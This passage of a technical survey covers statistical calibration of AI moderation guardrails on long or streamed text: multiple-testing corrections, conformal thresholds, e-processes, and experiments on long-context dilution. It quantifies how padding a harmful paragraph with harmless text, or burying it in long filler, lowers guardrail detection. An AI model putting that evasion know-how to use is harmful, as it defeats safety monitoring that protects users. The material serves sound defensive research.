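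That is a poor fit for crime fiction, where many harmless segments may score a little high. Positive dependence also makes Fisher's test flag too often. If the ten labels always err together, as in an earlier example, the test's false positive rate on the chapter is about 21% instead of 1%.

Which test detects more harm depends on how the harm is spread. Lin's notes compare Bonferroni with a chi-squared test, which is closely related to Fisher's, on a million hypotheses at the 5% level. With four strong effects, Bonferroni had a power of 94% and the chi-squared test 6%. With 2,400 weak effects, Bonferroni had 6% and the chi-squared test 66%. *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis* (2017) simulated only ten hypotheses, which is closer to the number of labels on a single segment. Bonferroni and Simes did best when one effect was real, and Fisher's test trailed by nearly 20 percentage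 points. Simes never did worse than Bonferroni, but its advantage was small. A team worried about one dangerous paragraph in a long text therefore has little reason to switch from Bonferroni, which is simpler.

### What happens when checks are correlated

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests are positively correlated. Schultzberg simulated eight metrics with a 5% target for the chance of at least one false alarm. Without correction, that chance was 34.0% for uncorrelated metrics and 8.9% for metrics with a correlation of 0.95. Bonferroni reduced these figures to 5.1% and 1.2%.

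When tests are correlated, Bonferroni's actual error rate falls further below the target α as tests are added. *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution* (2019) shows that for a large number of normal tests with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the rate is at most about α(1 − ρ), and checks this with simulations of 10,000 tests. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) shows that the rate approaches zero as the number of tests grows.

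At 200 checks the effect is milder. If every pair of harmless scores in the normal model has a correlation of 0.5, Bonferroni's threshold of 3.89 blocks about 0.6% of harmless chapters instead of 1%. A team that knew the correlation could lower the threshold to about 3.74 and catch 60% of harmful segments instead of 54%, but most of the drop from 95% would remain.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated a case of similar size, comparing every pair among 3 to 20 AI systems scored on the same items, which makes 190 comparisons for twenty systems. With a 5% target and continuous scores, Bonferroni and Holm had identical error rates, which fell from 4.2% with three systems to 2.3% with twenty. The Westfall–Young method, which reshuffles the data to estimate the dependence between comparisons, kept the error rate between 4.8% and 5.0%. Its power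 to single out the best system was only slightly higher than Bonferroni's, at 41.6% against 39.3%.

If the per-check rates are right, Bonferroni should also keep the overall false positive rate at or below its target in moderation, but the gap between the actual rate and the target will probably be different. The theoretical results assume normally distributed scores with the same correlation between every pair, which is unlikely to hold for a guardrail. The error rates in Schultzberg's and Arawjo's tests also follow from statistical theory or from reshuffling, whereas a moderation team can only estimate its own. If the real rate at the chosen threshold is 0.02% instead of 0.005%, 200 independent checks block 3.9% of harmless chapters, and no correction formula would reveal the error in the estimate.

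### The same paragraph in a longer text

The main objection to these corrections is that they protect readers unequally. In the normal model, the guardrail blocks a paragraph that scores 3.5 when someone submits it alone, because ten checks give a threshold of 3.09. Inside a chapter, where the threshold is 3.89, the same paragraph passes. It is just as harmful there, and anyone can get it past the guardrail by surrounding it with enough harmless text. On average, padding a harmful segment to the length of a novel lowers its chance of detection from 82% to 29%.

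I think this objection is right about any rule that blocks whole documents and holds the false positive rate the same whatever their length. Every possible reply requires dropping part of that rule.

One option is to keep the threshold constant and remove only the flagged segment. Each segment then has its own family of ten checks, so a threshold of 3.09 removes at most 1% of harmless segments and catches 82% of harmful ones, however long the text is. If the checks are independent, 18.1% of harmless chapters still lose at least one segment, but they lose about 275 words on average instead of all 5,000. This works well for a page of comments, but a missing piece can ruin a chapter or a computer program. If a model is writing the text, the system can replace the segment instead. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a guardrail that backtracks when it rejects a claim in the model's answer.

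Removing single segments also makes it reasonable to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong (counted as zero when nothing is flagged). *Classification testing* (2026) recommends family-wise control when even one error would be serious and false discovery control when some errors are acceptable. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iq/n, where q is the target rate, and flags the first i.

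Benjamini–Hochberg makes little sense within one document that the guardrail will block or release as a whole. If the document is harmless, every flag is wrong, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. *The p-filter* (2015) points out that Benjamini–Hochberg flags something exactly when Simes' test rejects. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each chapter with a 10% target could therefore remove text from 10% of harmless chapters, and when harm is rare, most of the removed segments would be harmless.

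Controlling the false discovery rate works better when the checks are grouped into a large batch, such as all the segments posted in a day. Suppose a million segments, scored on one label, include 1,000 harmful ones. If the target is for 10% of removed segments to be harmless, the threshold in the normal model is about 3.83, and the platform removes roughly 570 harmful segments and 63 harmless ones. Whether a segment is removed no longer depends on the length of its document, but it does depend on how much harm others posted that day. A chatbot can't use a daily batch because it has to answer within seconds.

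Another reply is to drop the fixed error rate and put a cost on each kind of error. Schultzberg notes that strict thresholds make sense when a false positive costs much more than a miss. Suppose a text has n segments scored on one label, and at most one of them is harmful. The evidence for harm is then the likelihood ratio from Lin's notes:

L = (1/n) Σ exp(4yᵢ − 8)

Here yᵢ is the score of segment i. To minimise the expected penalty, the guardrail should block when L times the prior odds of harm exceeds the penalty for a wrong block divided by the penalty for a miss.

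Weighing misses against wrong blocks doesn't by itself answer the objection, because L contains the factor 1/n. If a chapter is no more likely to contain harm than a single paragraph, the score needed to justify a block is about 0.75 higher for a 20-segment chapter than for the paragraph. If the probability of harm grows in proportion to length, the n cancels and the threshold is nearly constant. With one harmful segment in 100,000 and a miss 100 times as bad as a wrong block, that threshold is about 3.73, which catches 61% of harmful segments. The guardrail then blocks about 0.2% of harmless chapters but about 4% of harmless novels, on one label alone. If wrongly blocking a novel is worse than wrongly blocking a paragraph, the threshold should still rise with length. The right threshold therefore depends on whether longer texts contain proportionally more harm, which a platform can measure,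 and on how much weight the platform gives to a writer's lost work.

Adding a second review catches more harmful segments than the Bonferroni threshold does. Suppose the first stage uses the constant threshold of 3.09 and sends only flagged segments to a slower guardrail or a person. The first stage flags 82% of harmful segments. If the reviewer confirms 95% of those, the system catches 78% of harmful segments, compared with 54% under Bonferroni. The reviewer sees at most 1% of harmless segments, however long the text is.

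False positives still accumulate at the second stage. A harmless chapter sends an average of 0.2 false flags to review, so the reviewer can wrongly confirm up to 5% of them and still guarantee a document-level false positive rate of at most 1%. A harmless novel of 400 segments sends an average of four, so the same guarantee requires an error rate of at most 0.25%. That is hard to achieve on text that one classifier has already wrongly flagged, especially if the reviewer is a similar model that also flags the same morgue scene.

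## Setting the threshold from whole benign documents

A moderation team can set the threshold by running the finished guardrail on whole documents that someone has judged harmless, looking at how high their scores go, and choosing a threshold that would block few of them. The Bonferroni correction instead starts from the false positive rate of a single check and works up to the document. That requires the team to estimate the rate of a very rare event, and it ignores how false flags cluster.

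With one common threshold, the OR rule depends only on a document's highest score (the document maximum), so the team needs only one of the 200 scores from the novelist's chapter. Extra segments and labels still cause extra false positives by raising the document maxima, which the team can measure.

### From document maxima to a threshold

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect n harmless documents from the kind of traffic that the guardrail will face. These documents are the calibration set, and the team must not use them to train or test the guardrail.
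2. Run the complete guardrail on each document, with the same segments, labels and repeated readings as in actual use, and record the document maximum.
3. Sort the n maxima from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest maximum, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the target document-level false positive rate.
5. Flag a new document if its maximum is above the threshold.

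With 999 harmless chapters and a 1% target, k is 990, so the threshold is the 990th lowest maximum score, and nine chapters score above it. The novelist's chapter has a highest score of 0.86. It passes if the threshold is 0.91, but the assistant still blocks it if the threshold is 0.84.

The "document" should be whatever the system acts on. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a study of alarms for AI agents, takes the highest score within each task because the burden of false alarms depends on how many tasks they affect. If one flag ends the novelist's conversation, the team has to calibrate on whole harmless conversations, including all five drafts of the chapter.

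This method also works when a slower guardrail has to confirm each flag. The team then records the highest score among the segments that the slower guardrail would confirm. Calibration takes more compute, because the slower guardrail has to judge every segment that might come near the threshold.

### Dependence between checks

The procedure doesn't require an estimate of how the checks depend on one another. If a morgue scene raises the scores for three labels in four neighbouring segments, the twelve high scores still produce only one maximum. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of scores, the 99th percentile of the document maxima is 3.74, so a team with enough harmless documents would get that threshold instead of Bonferroni's 3.89. If the checks were independent, the procedure would give about 3.89.

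In *Max-Rank*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to the Westfall–Young method, which compares each result with the distribution of the largest result in reshuffled data. Moderation uses harmless documents instead of reshuffled data. Timans and colleagues say several research groups had taken the maximum of their scores without recognising this as a case of Westfall–Young.

Their tests concern numerical predictions, where the equivalent of a false positive is a true value that falls outside its predicted interval. In one test, a model predicted 16 quantities from product pricing data, and the intervals were meant to contain all 16 true values 90% of the time. Without correction, they did so only 50% of the time. The Bonferroni correction raised this to 96%, above the target, with an average interval width of 794. Calibrating on the largest error in each example gave the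 intended 90%, with an average width of 582.

### Labels on different scales

Using the same threshold for every label works badly if the labels have different scales. For example, violence scores might often reach 0.80 in harmless fiction, while self-harm scores rarely pass 0.10. Nearly all the maxima would then be violence scores, and the resulting threshold would let through a self-harm score of 0.30, even though that is far above the normal range for self-harm. The document-level false positive rate would still be right, but the guardrail would miss most self-harm.

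Timans and colleagues ran a test on website traffic with three quantities to predict. Calibrating on the largest raw error gave intervals with an average width of 53.8, wider than the 46.7 from Bonferroni. Converting the errors to ranks first reduced the average width to 32.3.

A moderation team can convert its scores in a similar way. For each label, it takes a separate set of harmless documents and records each document's highest score on that label. It then replaces each new score with the share of those documents whose highest score is lower. If a self-harm score of 0.30 and a violence score of 0.93 each exceed 99.9% of the highest scores for their label, both become 0.999. The team then applies one threshold to each document's highest converted score, which corresponds to a different cut-off on each label's original scores. The team can also make the check more sensitive to a particular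 label, such as sexual content involving minors, by giving it a larger share of the error budget in the conversion.

Separate data keep the argument simple, because the conversion is already fixed when the team runs the calibration documents. A bad conversion can then reduce recall but can't break the limit on false positives. (Timans and colleagues rank scores within the calibration set itself and give a separate proof for that version.)

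The separate set must be fairly large. Every score above the highest one in the set converts to 100%. With 500 documents and ten independent labels, about 2% of harmless texts would reach 100% on some label. A 1% target would then put the threshold at 100%, which no score can exceed, so the guardrail would flag nothing. Timans and colleagues needed roughly 100 examples per test in simulations with a 5% target and independent tests. At that rate, ten labels would need roughly 1,000 documents. A 1% target would need about 5,000 documents to produce the same number of extreme scores.

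### Control on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that this kind of calibration limits the expected value of any bounded loss that cannot increase as the setting becomes stricter. For a harmless document i with maximum Mᵢ, the loss under the OR rule is

Lᵢ(τ) = 1 if Mᵢ > τ, and 0 otherwise

The expected value of this loss is the document-level false positive rate. Conformal risk control chooses the lowest threshold τ for which

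(number of calibration documents with Mᵢ > τ, plus 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the next document, which the team counts as a false positive before seeing it. For a yes-or-no loss such as this one, the formula gives the same threshold as the k-th lowest maximum.

One can see why it works by adding the next harmless document to the n calibration documents. Let τ* be the lowest threshold that no more than a share α of all n + 1 documents exceed. If the documents are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution, the new document is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so it exceeds τ* with probability at most α. The team can't calculate τ* without the new document, but its own threshold is never lower, because the team set it as if the new document would exceed it. Raising a threshold never creates a flag, so the new document exceeds the team's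 threshold with probability at most α as well.

The last step needs a loss that never rises with the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates this part of the proof from the rest and shows that other losses need a different kind of stability. One such loss is the share of flags that are wrong, which can rise when a stricter threshold removes mostly correct flags. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss can rise with the threshold, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

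*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to monitoring text as a language model writes it. The scores measure safety instead of risk, so the monitor raises an alarm when any score falls below a threshold λ, which is set to the highest value that meets the target. If risk is 1 minus safety, this is the same rule with τ = 1 − λ.

A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration documents. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest of their maximum scores, and a new harmless document has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring the highest of the 100. If there were only 98, the formula would give no finite threshold, and the guardrail would have to release everything.

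The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. Suppose many teams each calibrate the same guardrail on their own 99 documents. If the documents are independent and the maxima have no ties, about 37% of the teams would have a true false positive rate above 1%, 14% would be above 2%, and 5% above 3%. With 999 documents each, 90% of the teams would have a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%.

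### Control with high confidence

A team that draws one calibration set and keeps its threshold for months may want confidence that this particular threshold meets the false positive target, since a method that meets the target on average can still miss it on a single set. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation of the usual practice, which is to choose the threshold that just meets the target on the data at hand. Across 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 harmless examples and a target of 5%, the true false positive rate was above 5% about half the time. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

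Their alternative belongs to Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. They also use a k-th lowest score, but choose k more cautiously. The true rate can exceed α only if at least k of the n calibration scores fall below the true (1 − α) quantile. The number that fall below it follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of a bad threshold is at most

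v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j documents out of n. The team picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ, the risk of a bad threshold that it accepts. Applied to document maxima, this limits the document-level rate.

The strictest choice is k = n, which sets the threshold at the highest of the documents' maximum scores. The failure probability is then (1 − α)ⁿ, and keeping it at or below δ requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) calibration documents. A 1% target with 95% confidence requires 299 documents.

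| Harmless calibration documents | Documents above threshold, average control | Documents above threshold, 95% confidence | Mean true rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | no threshold possible | – |
| 299 | 2 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 83 | 0.84% |

The last column shows the effect of requiring confidence that the false positive rate stays within the permitted limit. With 299 documents, the threshold must be set for about a third of that limit, so the guardrail misses more harm. A larger calibration set recovers most of the lost detection.

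*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) reaches the same kind of guarantee through an upper confidence bound. For each possible threshold, the method calculates an upper bound on the true false positive rate that holds with probability 1 − δ, then chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is no more than α. With an exact binomial bound, this is identical to Tong and colleagues' rule. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also covers losses between 0 and 1 but is slightly stricter here, allowing three of 1,000 documents above the threshold instead of four.

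*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that, under this guarantee, the true rate exceeds the target only if the team draws a bad calibration set, which happens with probability at most δ. The team can't tell whether its own calibration set is a bad one.

Gao points out that the high-confidence limit also requires independent documents, while control on average requires only exchangeability. Thirty chapters of one crime novel do not count as thirty independent documents. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless examples, and even a 10% target needs 29 at 95% confidence. The alarm therefore stayed off, and Gao did not count the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

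Ties are less of a problem. If scores come in coarse steps, many documents may share the same maximum score. Flagging only scores strictly above the threshold still keeps the false positive rate within the limit, though the rate may then be well below it.

### What calibration costs

A team needs 20,000 harmless segments, or 1,000 chapters, to expect even one score above the Bonferroni level for 200 checks. To be 95% confident about a single label, it needs about 60,000 independent scores. Setting the threshold from whole chapters takes fewer segments, since 99 chapters contain 1,980 and 299 chapters contain 5,980. Putting the labels on a common scale reduces this advantage somewhat.

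However, with calibration sets as small as 99 documents under average control, or 299 at 95% confidence, the highest-scoring document alone determines the threshold. If a reviewer has wrongly judged one threatening letter to be harmless and it scores 0.99, the guardrail will release nearly everything. The team should therefore reread the highest-scoring documents and may remove any that break the policy. If it also removes harmless documents because they look unusual, the threshold will be too low and the guarantee will no longer hold.

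The cautious rule for k also keeps the average false positive rate at or below α + δ, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) note in *E-valuator*. They use this rule and assign nine tenths of the total to α and one tenth to δ. For a 1% total, this takes at least 765 documents, so conformal risk control is a better choice for a team that only wants control on average.

### Long documents behind an average

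Neither guarantee holds separately for each document length. Suppose 90% of harmless documents have one check and the other 10% have 50 independent checks. If every check uses the same threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.18% per check, the overall rate per document is 1%. But the guardrail blocks 0.18% of the short documents and 8.4% of the long ones, and the long ones account for 84% of all false positives. More calibration data would not fix this imbalance, because the overall target is already met.

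A team can equalize false positive rates by grouping documents by length and calibrating a threshold for each group. In the normal model, the common threshold is about 2.92, which catches 86% of harmful segments in short and long documents alike. With a 1% false positive limit for each group, the threshold falls to 2.33 for short documents and rises to 3.54 for long ones. The guardrail then catches 95% of harmful segments in short documents but only 68% in long ones. Separate thresholds therefore bring back the problem that a harmful paragraph is more likely to be missed in a longer document, and the team has to decide whether equal false positive rates for writers justify this.

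Separate groups also require more documents. Four length groups need 396 documents in total for control on average, or 1,196 for 95% confidence in each group separately. If the team wants 95% confidence that all four groups meet the target, it can divide δ by four, which raises the minimum to 437 documents per group, or 1,748 in total.

These minimums produce very noisy thresholds. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule of thumb. Their detector estimates whether the ideas in a document came from a person or an AI, and a false positive is a human document that it labels as AI. They fit a threshold only if they expect at least 25 false positives in the calibration data. With 80,000 human documents, they can set an overall threshold for target false positive rates as low as about 0.03%, and with 10,000 in each of eight formats, such as news articles and personal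 blogs, they can set separate thresholds for rates down to 0.25%.

Under this rule, a 1% target needs 2,500 harmless documents per group. The true rate would then typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the target, compared with about 1 point for a threshold set from 99 documents. If only one document in ten is long, a random sample would need about 25,000 documents to include 2,500 long ones, so it makes sense to seek out long documents.

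Rajendhran and colleagues grouped texts by format rather than length. On 504 expert reviews from another dataset, their overall threshold wrongly flagged 2.6%, while the threshold for the matching format wrongly flagged 12.1%. Thresholds for narrower groups can fit their calibration data better and still do worse on other data.

A team with few long documents could adjust for length without grouping documents. It would use separate data to estimate the typical maximum score of a harmless document at each length, subtract that estimate from each document's actual maximum, and set the threshold on the difference. A poor estimate wouldn't break the overall limit on false positives, but it could spread them unevenly across lengths.

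### Streams of unknown length

While a chatbot is streaming an answer, the answer's final length is unknown, so the guardrail can't assign it to a length group. A constant threshold is still valid if the team calibrates it on complete harmless answers with the usual mix of lengths. The guardrail can then check each sentence as it arrives without further correction.

An e-process is an alternative that accumulates evidence from one segment to the next. It starts at 1. After each segment, the guardrail multiplies it by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new score in a harmful text divided by its probability in a harmless one, both given the earlier scores. In a harmless text, the expected value of this ratio is 1, so the product does not grow on average. Ville's inequality (1939) limits the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α to at most α, however long the text. For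 a 1% target, the guardrail would flag the answer when the product reaches 100. This threshold needs no calibration documents if the probabilities are exactly right.

Sadhuka and colleagues prove that no other e-process accumulates evidence faster, as measured by the expected logarithm. This should help with harm that builds up over many segments, but it's less attractive for catching a single dangerous paragraph. Suppose a team designs the process for one label in the normal model and assumes that one in twenty segments of a harmful text is harmful. A score of y then multiplies the product by 0.95 + 0.05 exp(4y − 8). A score of 3.90 in the first segment triggers a flag, but later segments usually need a higher score because each ordinary segment shrinks the product by nearly 5%. If the first segment is harmful, the process flags it about 54% of the time. A Bonferroni threshold for 20 segments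 would be 3.29 and would catch 76% of harmful segments, though its limit on false positives would apply only to texts of up to 20 segments.

In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities, and when they are estimated, the false alarm rate can exceed the limit. Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-processes on AI agents, where a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. They estimated the ratios from past runs and applied a modern variant of Ville's limit. The false alarm rate exceeded the target on two of the three datasets in their main comparison.

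They solve this by calibrating the e-process like any other score. They record the highest value it reached in each successful run and set the limit at a high value from that list. On a set of questions that require several steps of research, with a generous target of stopping at most 40% of successful runs, this caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. The same calibration on the raw scores caught 36% and stopped 12%. The raw-score threshold was much stricter than it had to be, perhaps because many runs had tied scores, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of accumulating evidence. Schirmer and colleagues tested both approaches on other data and found the raw-score threshold competitive.

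### Many segments and many candidate settings

Calibration can create a second multiple comparisons problem, unrelated to text length. If a team tries many settings on the same calibration documents and keeps one that appears to meet the target, a bad setting may pass by luck, and the risk grows with the number of settings tried.

*Learn then Test* (2021) runs a hypothesis test on each candidate setting. The null hypothesis is that the setting's true error rate is above α, and rejecting it certifies the setting. For a document-level false positive rate, the p-value is the probability of getting at most the observed number of false positives among n documents if the true rate were exactly α. The method then controls the family-wise error rate across the candidates. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply it to computer code in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* and return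 no setting if none passes.

Suppose a team compares 50 combinations of thresholds for its ten labels, with a 1% target and 95% confidence. Dividing δ by 50 raises the minimum calibration set from 299 documents to 688. This minimum is the same for chapters of 20 segments and novels of 400, because each document counts once, as either flagged or not. Dividing by the 200 checks as well would correct for the segments twice.

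A team choosing a single threshold under the OR rule can test many candidate values without correcting for the number of tests. The false positive rate can only rise as the threshold falls, so the team can start at the highest value, move down, and stop at the first one that fails its test. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) describes this as fixed sequence testing. Combinations of ten thresholds have no such order, since one combination may be stricter on violence but laxer on self-harm than another. If the team first converts the labels' scores to a common scale, it has only one threshold to choose and avoids this problem.

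*C-SafeGen* also corrects for the number of settings. It gives each candidate configuration of the text generator a share δⱼ of the total δ and certifies those whose p-values are small enough. It limits the risk of unsafe output, as judged by the guardrail itself. The certificate therefore does not limit how often the guardrail rejects harmless text or misses harm.

Some guardrails return only a flag or a coarse severity level, so the team has no threshold to adjust. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) calibrate the written instructions instead. They generate a fixed pool of prompts for the language model acting as the guardrail and apply a Bonferroni correction for the size of the pool. Among the prompts that meet their limit on missed attacks, they choose the one that lets through the most harmless requests. The same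 steps would work for false positives, with harmless documents in place of attacks. The Bonferroni correction is valid only if the team writes all the prompts before it sees any calibration results. For prompts written in response to earlier results, Jawad and colleagues limit how much the search can learn from the calibration set and stop the search when it reaches that limit.

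## Experiments on longer text and on rules for combining segment scores

The false positive rates in the crime-novel example come from assumed error rates. Several experiments test real guardrails on longer texts, or on answers scored repeatedly as they grow. The results depend heavily on how the guardrail combines its scores.

### Reading a long text in one pass

Chen and colleagues hid short harmful and harmless passages from 17 safety benchmarks in filler from English Wikipedia, making texts of 256 to 32,768 words. The main test had 17,600 texts with a harmful passage and 12,800 with a harmless one. They tested 15 guardrails, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting.

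When the guardrails read each text in one pass, average recall fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768 words. The share of harmless texts that they correctly passed rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

That small average combines two opposite trends. Eleven of the 15 guardrails flagged fewer harmless texts at the greatest length than at the shortest. ShieldGemma-9B flagged nothing at the greatest length, so its false positive rate and recall were both zero. The other four guardrails flagged more harmless texts, but they also produced garbled answers, which the scoring counts as errors. WildGuard-7B's false positive rate rose from 16% to 43%, and nearly 40% of its answers at the greatest length were unreadable.

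A guardrail that reads the text once makes only one check, so false positives generally don't accumulate, and the problem is instead that it misses harmful content.

Chen and colleagues attribute most of the missed harm to dilution: the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of a longer text. To separate dilution from length, they filled whole texts with copies of the harmful passage. Recall then fell by 18 points instead of about 50. In six of the guardrails, they also measured attention to the harmful passage at the point of the verdict, and it was three to five times lower in the longest texts than in the shortest. Hiding all the filler from these guardrails raised recall on long texts from 47.8% to 70.2%. Hiding the harmful passage and keeping only an equal amount of filler lowered recall to 24.0%, so shortening the text alone does not explain the gain.

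### Splitting the text and flagging on any segment

Splitting long texts into segments reverses the dilution. Chen and colleagues ran the same six guardrails on every segment and combined the results with the OR rule. At 32,768 words, this raised the average F1 score from 40.2 to between 76.1 and 78.1, depending on segment size.

Splitting slightly lowered F1 on the shortest texts, from 82.7 to between 81.5 and 81.9 at 256 words. The score fell to 81.7 even with 256-word segments, which leave a 256-word text in one piece, so extra checks can't be the whole explanation. Something else about the procedure, perhaps the way it reformats the text, seems to lower F1 by about a point.

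F1 is a poor guide to false positives here. At each length, 58% of the texts are harmful, so a guardrail that flagged every text would have an F1 of 73.3, not far below the best result for splitting at 32,768 words. An appendix gives the false positive rates. The table shows them for the six guardrails, with the number of segments in brackets. The one-pass column averages those guardrails' separate results.

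| Length of text | One pass | 512-word segments | 256-word segments | 128-word segments | 64-word segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 14.7% | 14.2% (1) | 14.2% (1) | 17.8% (2) | 21.8% (4) |
| 1,024 words | 16.3% | 16.6% (2) | 20.8% (4) | 24.9% (8) | 30.8% (16) |
| 4,096 words | 18.6% | 22.2% (8) | 27.8% (16) | 35.2% (32) | 44.3% (64) |
| 16,384 words | 17.0% | 29.7% (32) | 39.1% (64) | 48.9% (128) | 64.2% (256) |
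| 32,768 words | 15.8% | 34.9% (64) | 45.4% (128) | 57.7% (256) | 75.5% (512) |

The one-pass rate stays between 15% and 19%, while the rate with 64-word segments rises from 22% to 75%. This is the clearest measurement of accumulation in these experiments.

The number of segments seems to affect the false positive rate more than the number of words does. Texts with 64 segments have false positive rates between 35% and 44%, although the longest have eight times as many words as the shortest. At the same segment count, smaller segments produce somewhat more false positives. They give the guardrail less context and are more likely to split a harmless passage in an awkward place.

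Segment sizes with similar F1 scores can produce very different errors. On texts of 32,768 words, 64-word segments score 76.1 and 512-word segments score 77.5, but the false positive rates imply recall of roughly 95% with the small segments and 79% with the large ones. Using the small segments catches more harm but also blocks more than twice as many harmless texts. A platform could reasonably prefer either size.

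The false positive rate rises more slowly than it would if errors were independent. With 256-word segments, if the hidden passage accounts for the initial 14.2% and errors on the filler segments are independent, the rate of 39.1% at 64 segments would imply about 57% at 128 segments. The measured rate is 45.4%. The gap may come partly from errors clustering in particular texts and partly from averaging the six guardrails, because a guardrail that already flags most harmless texts has little room to get worse.

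### What the filler leaves out

To make sure the Wikipedia filler was harmless, Chen and colleagues split the articles into chunks of up to 2,048 characters and ran a set of guardrails on each chunk twice, once as a user's prompt and once as a model's response. They dropped any chunk that any guardrail flagged either time. This also removed many of the passages on which false positives would otherwise have accumulated.

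The rates still rose, probably in part because the segments don't line up with the cleaned chunks. A 64-word segment may start partway through a sentence about a massacre and lose the context that made the sentence acceptable, or it may join the end of one article to the start of another. The rise would presumably be steeper on ordinary Wikipedia text.

The rates themselves are biased in a different way, because several of the benchmarks behind the hidden passages, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, collect harmless prompts that look dangerous. A starting rate of 14% is therefore a poor guide to the rate for cookbooks or tax questions. The way the rates increase is more informative than any single figure in the table.

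A second test hid 800 of the passages in other kinds of filler: real conversations with chatbots, computer code, and Chinese Wikipedia. Dilution appeared in all three, with average recall falling between the shortest and longest texts by 41 points for conversations, 35 for code and 33 for Chinese text. Splitting each text into segments of a size chosen for that text raised F1 by 24.0, 12.1 and 16.7 points respectively.

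Chen and colleagues describe no cleaning of the filler taken from real conversations, and they report no false positive rates for it. That is unfortunate because this filler is the closest to what a chatbot's guardrail checks, but the rates would be hard to interpret without some human review. An uncleaned conversation may contain a passage that breaks the rules, and a correct flag on that passage would be counted as a false positive if the hidden passage was harmless.

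The recommended system chooses a segment size, or leaves the text whole, according to the text's length and whether a user or a model wrote it. It also keeps any flag from the one-pass reading. Over all lengths, the false positive rate in the main test rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. On two other sets of long model answers, it went from 26.3% to 31.5% and from 24.9% to 23.7%. The decrease is odd, because a system that keeps every one-pass flag can't produce fewer flags. Garbled one-pass answers are a plausible explanation. They count as errors even though they aren't flags, and the guardrail may give readable answers on shorter segments.

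The system also raised recall to 100% on a set of attacks that bury a harmful request under many examples. This set contains no harmless texts, so flagging everything would also have scored 100%.

Chen and colleagues countered dilution without adding checks by sharpening the focus of a small group of attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much weight the model gives each word. These heads respond especially strongly to harmful passages, and the guardrail still processes the text as a whole. In the main test, F1 rose from 64.9 to 76.4, compared with 82.0 for splitting, and the false positive rate was 21.9% instead of 29.4%. The method requires access to the guardrail's internals, so a company that rents its guardrail from another provider usually couldn't use it.

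### Rescoring an answer after every sentence

A streaming guardrail can also accumulate false positives on a fairly short text, because it judges the opening sentences many times. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested this with ResponseGuard, a guardrail for text and images. After each new sentence, ResponseGuard scores the whole answer so far and stops it if the probability of harm reaches a threshold.

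It can do this because one verdict takes 68 milliseconds, compared with about ten seconds for a guardrail that writes out its reasoning first. Fast checks help catch harm early, but they also make it easy to run a great many.

At a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished. The median stop came 7% of the way into the answer. It also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. Na points out that this threshold favours early interception and that an ordinary deployment would choose a stricter one. At 0.56, ResponseGuard still stopped 94.3% of harmful answers, but there is no matching figure for benign answers.

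A more serious gap is the lack of a one-pass false positive rate, measured on finished answers at the same threshold. Without it, nobody can tell how many of the interruptions come from repeated scoring and how many from answers that ResponseGuard would have flagged anyway. ResponseGuard's average precision and recall on text benchmarks, 81.7% and 87.1%, would imply a one-pass false positive rate of about 20% on a balanced test set, so repeated scoring might add something like nine points. But those benchmarks include prompts as well as answers, and not all of them are balanced, so the estimate is very rough.

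A team can at least set a stricter threshold for ResponseGuard, because its scores take many values between 0 and 1. The reasoning guardrail that Na compared it with gave 99.8% of its verdicts a score of practically 0 or 1. When Na limited that guardrail to a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. The Bonferroni correction would be useless for such a guardrail.

Yu and colleagues made a wider comparison, running eight models on growing answers from five test sets. Their own guardrail, SentGuard, had a streaming false positive rate of 15.2% on the Safe-RLHF set but under 5% on XSTest and WildGuardTest. Their "sentences" are short because a comma also ends one. The average answer has 160 tokens in 16 pieces, so a guardrail checks it about every ten tokens.

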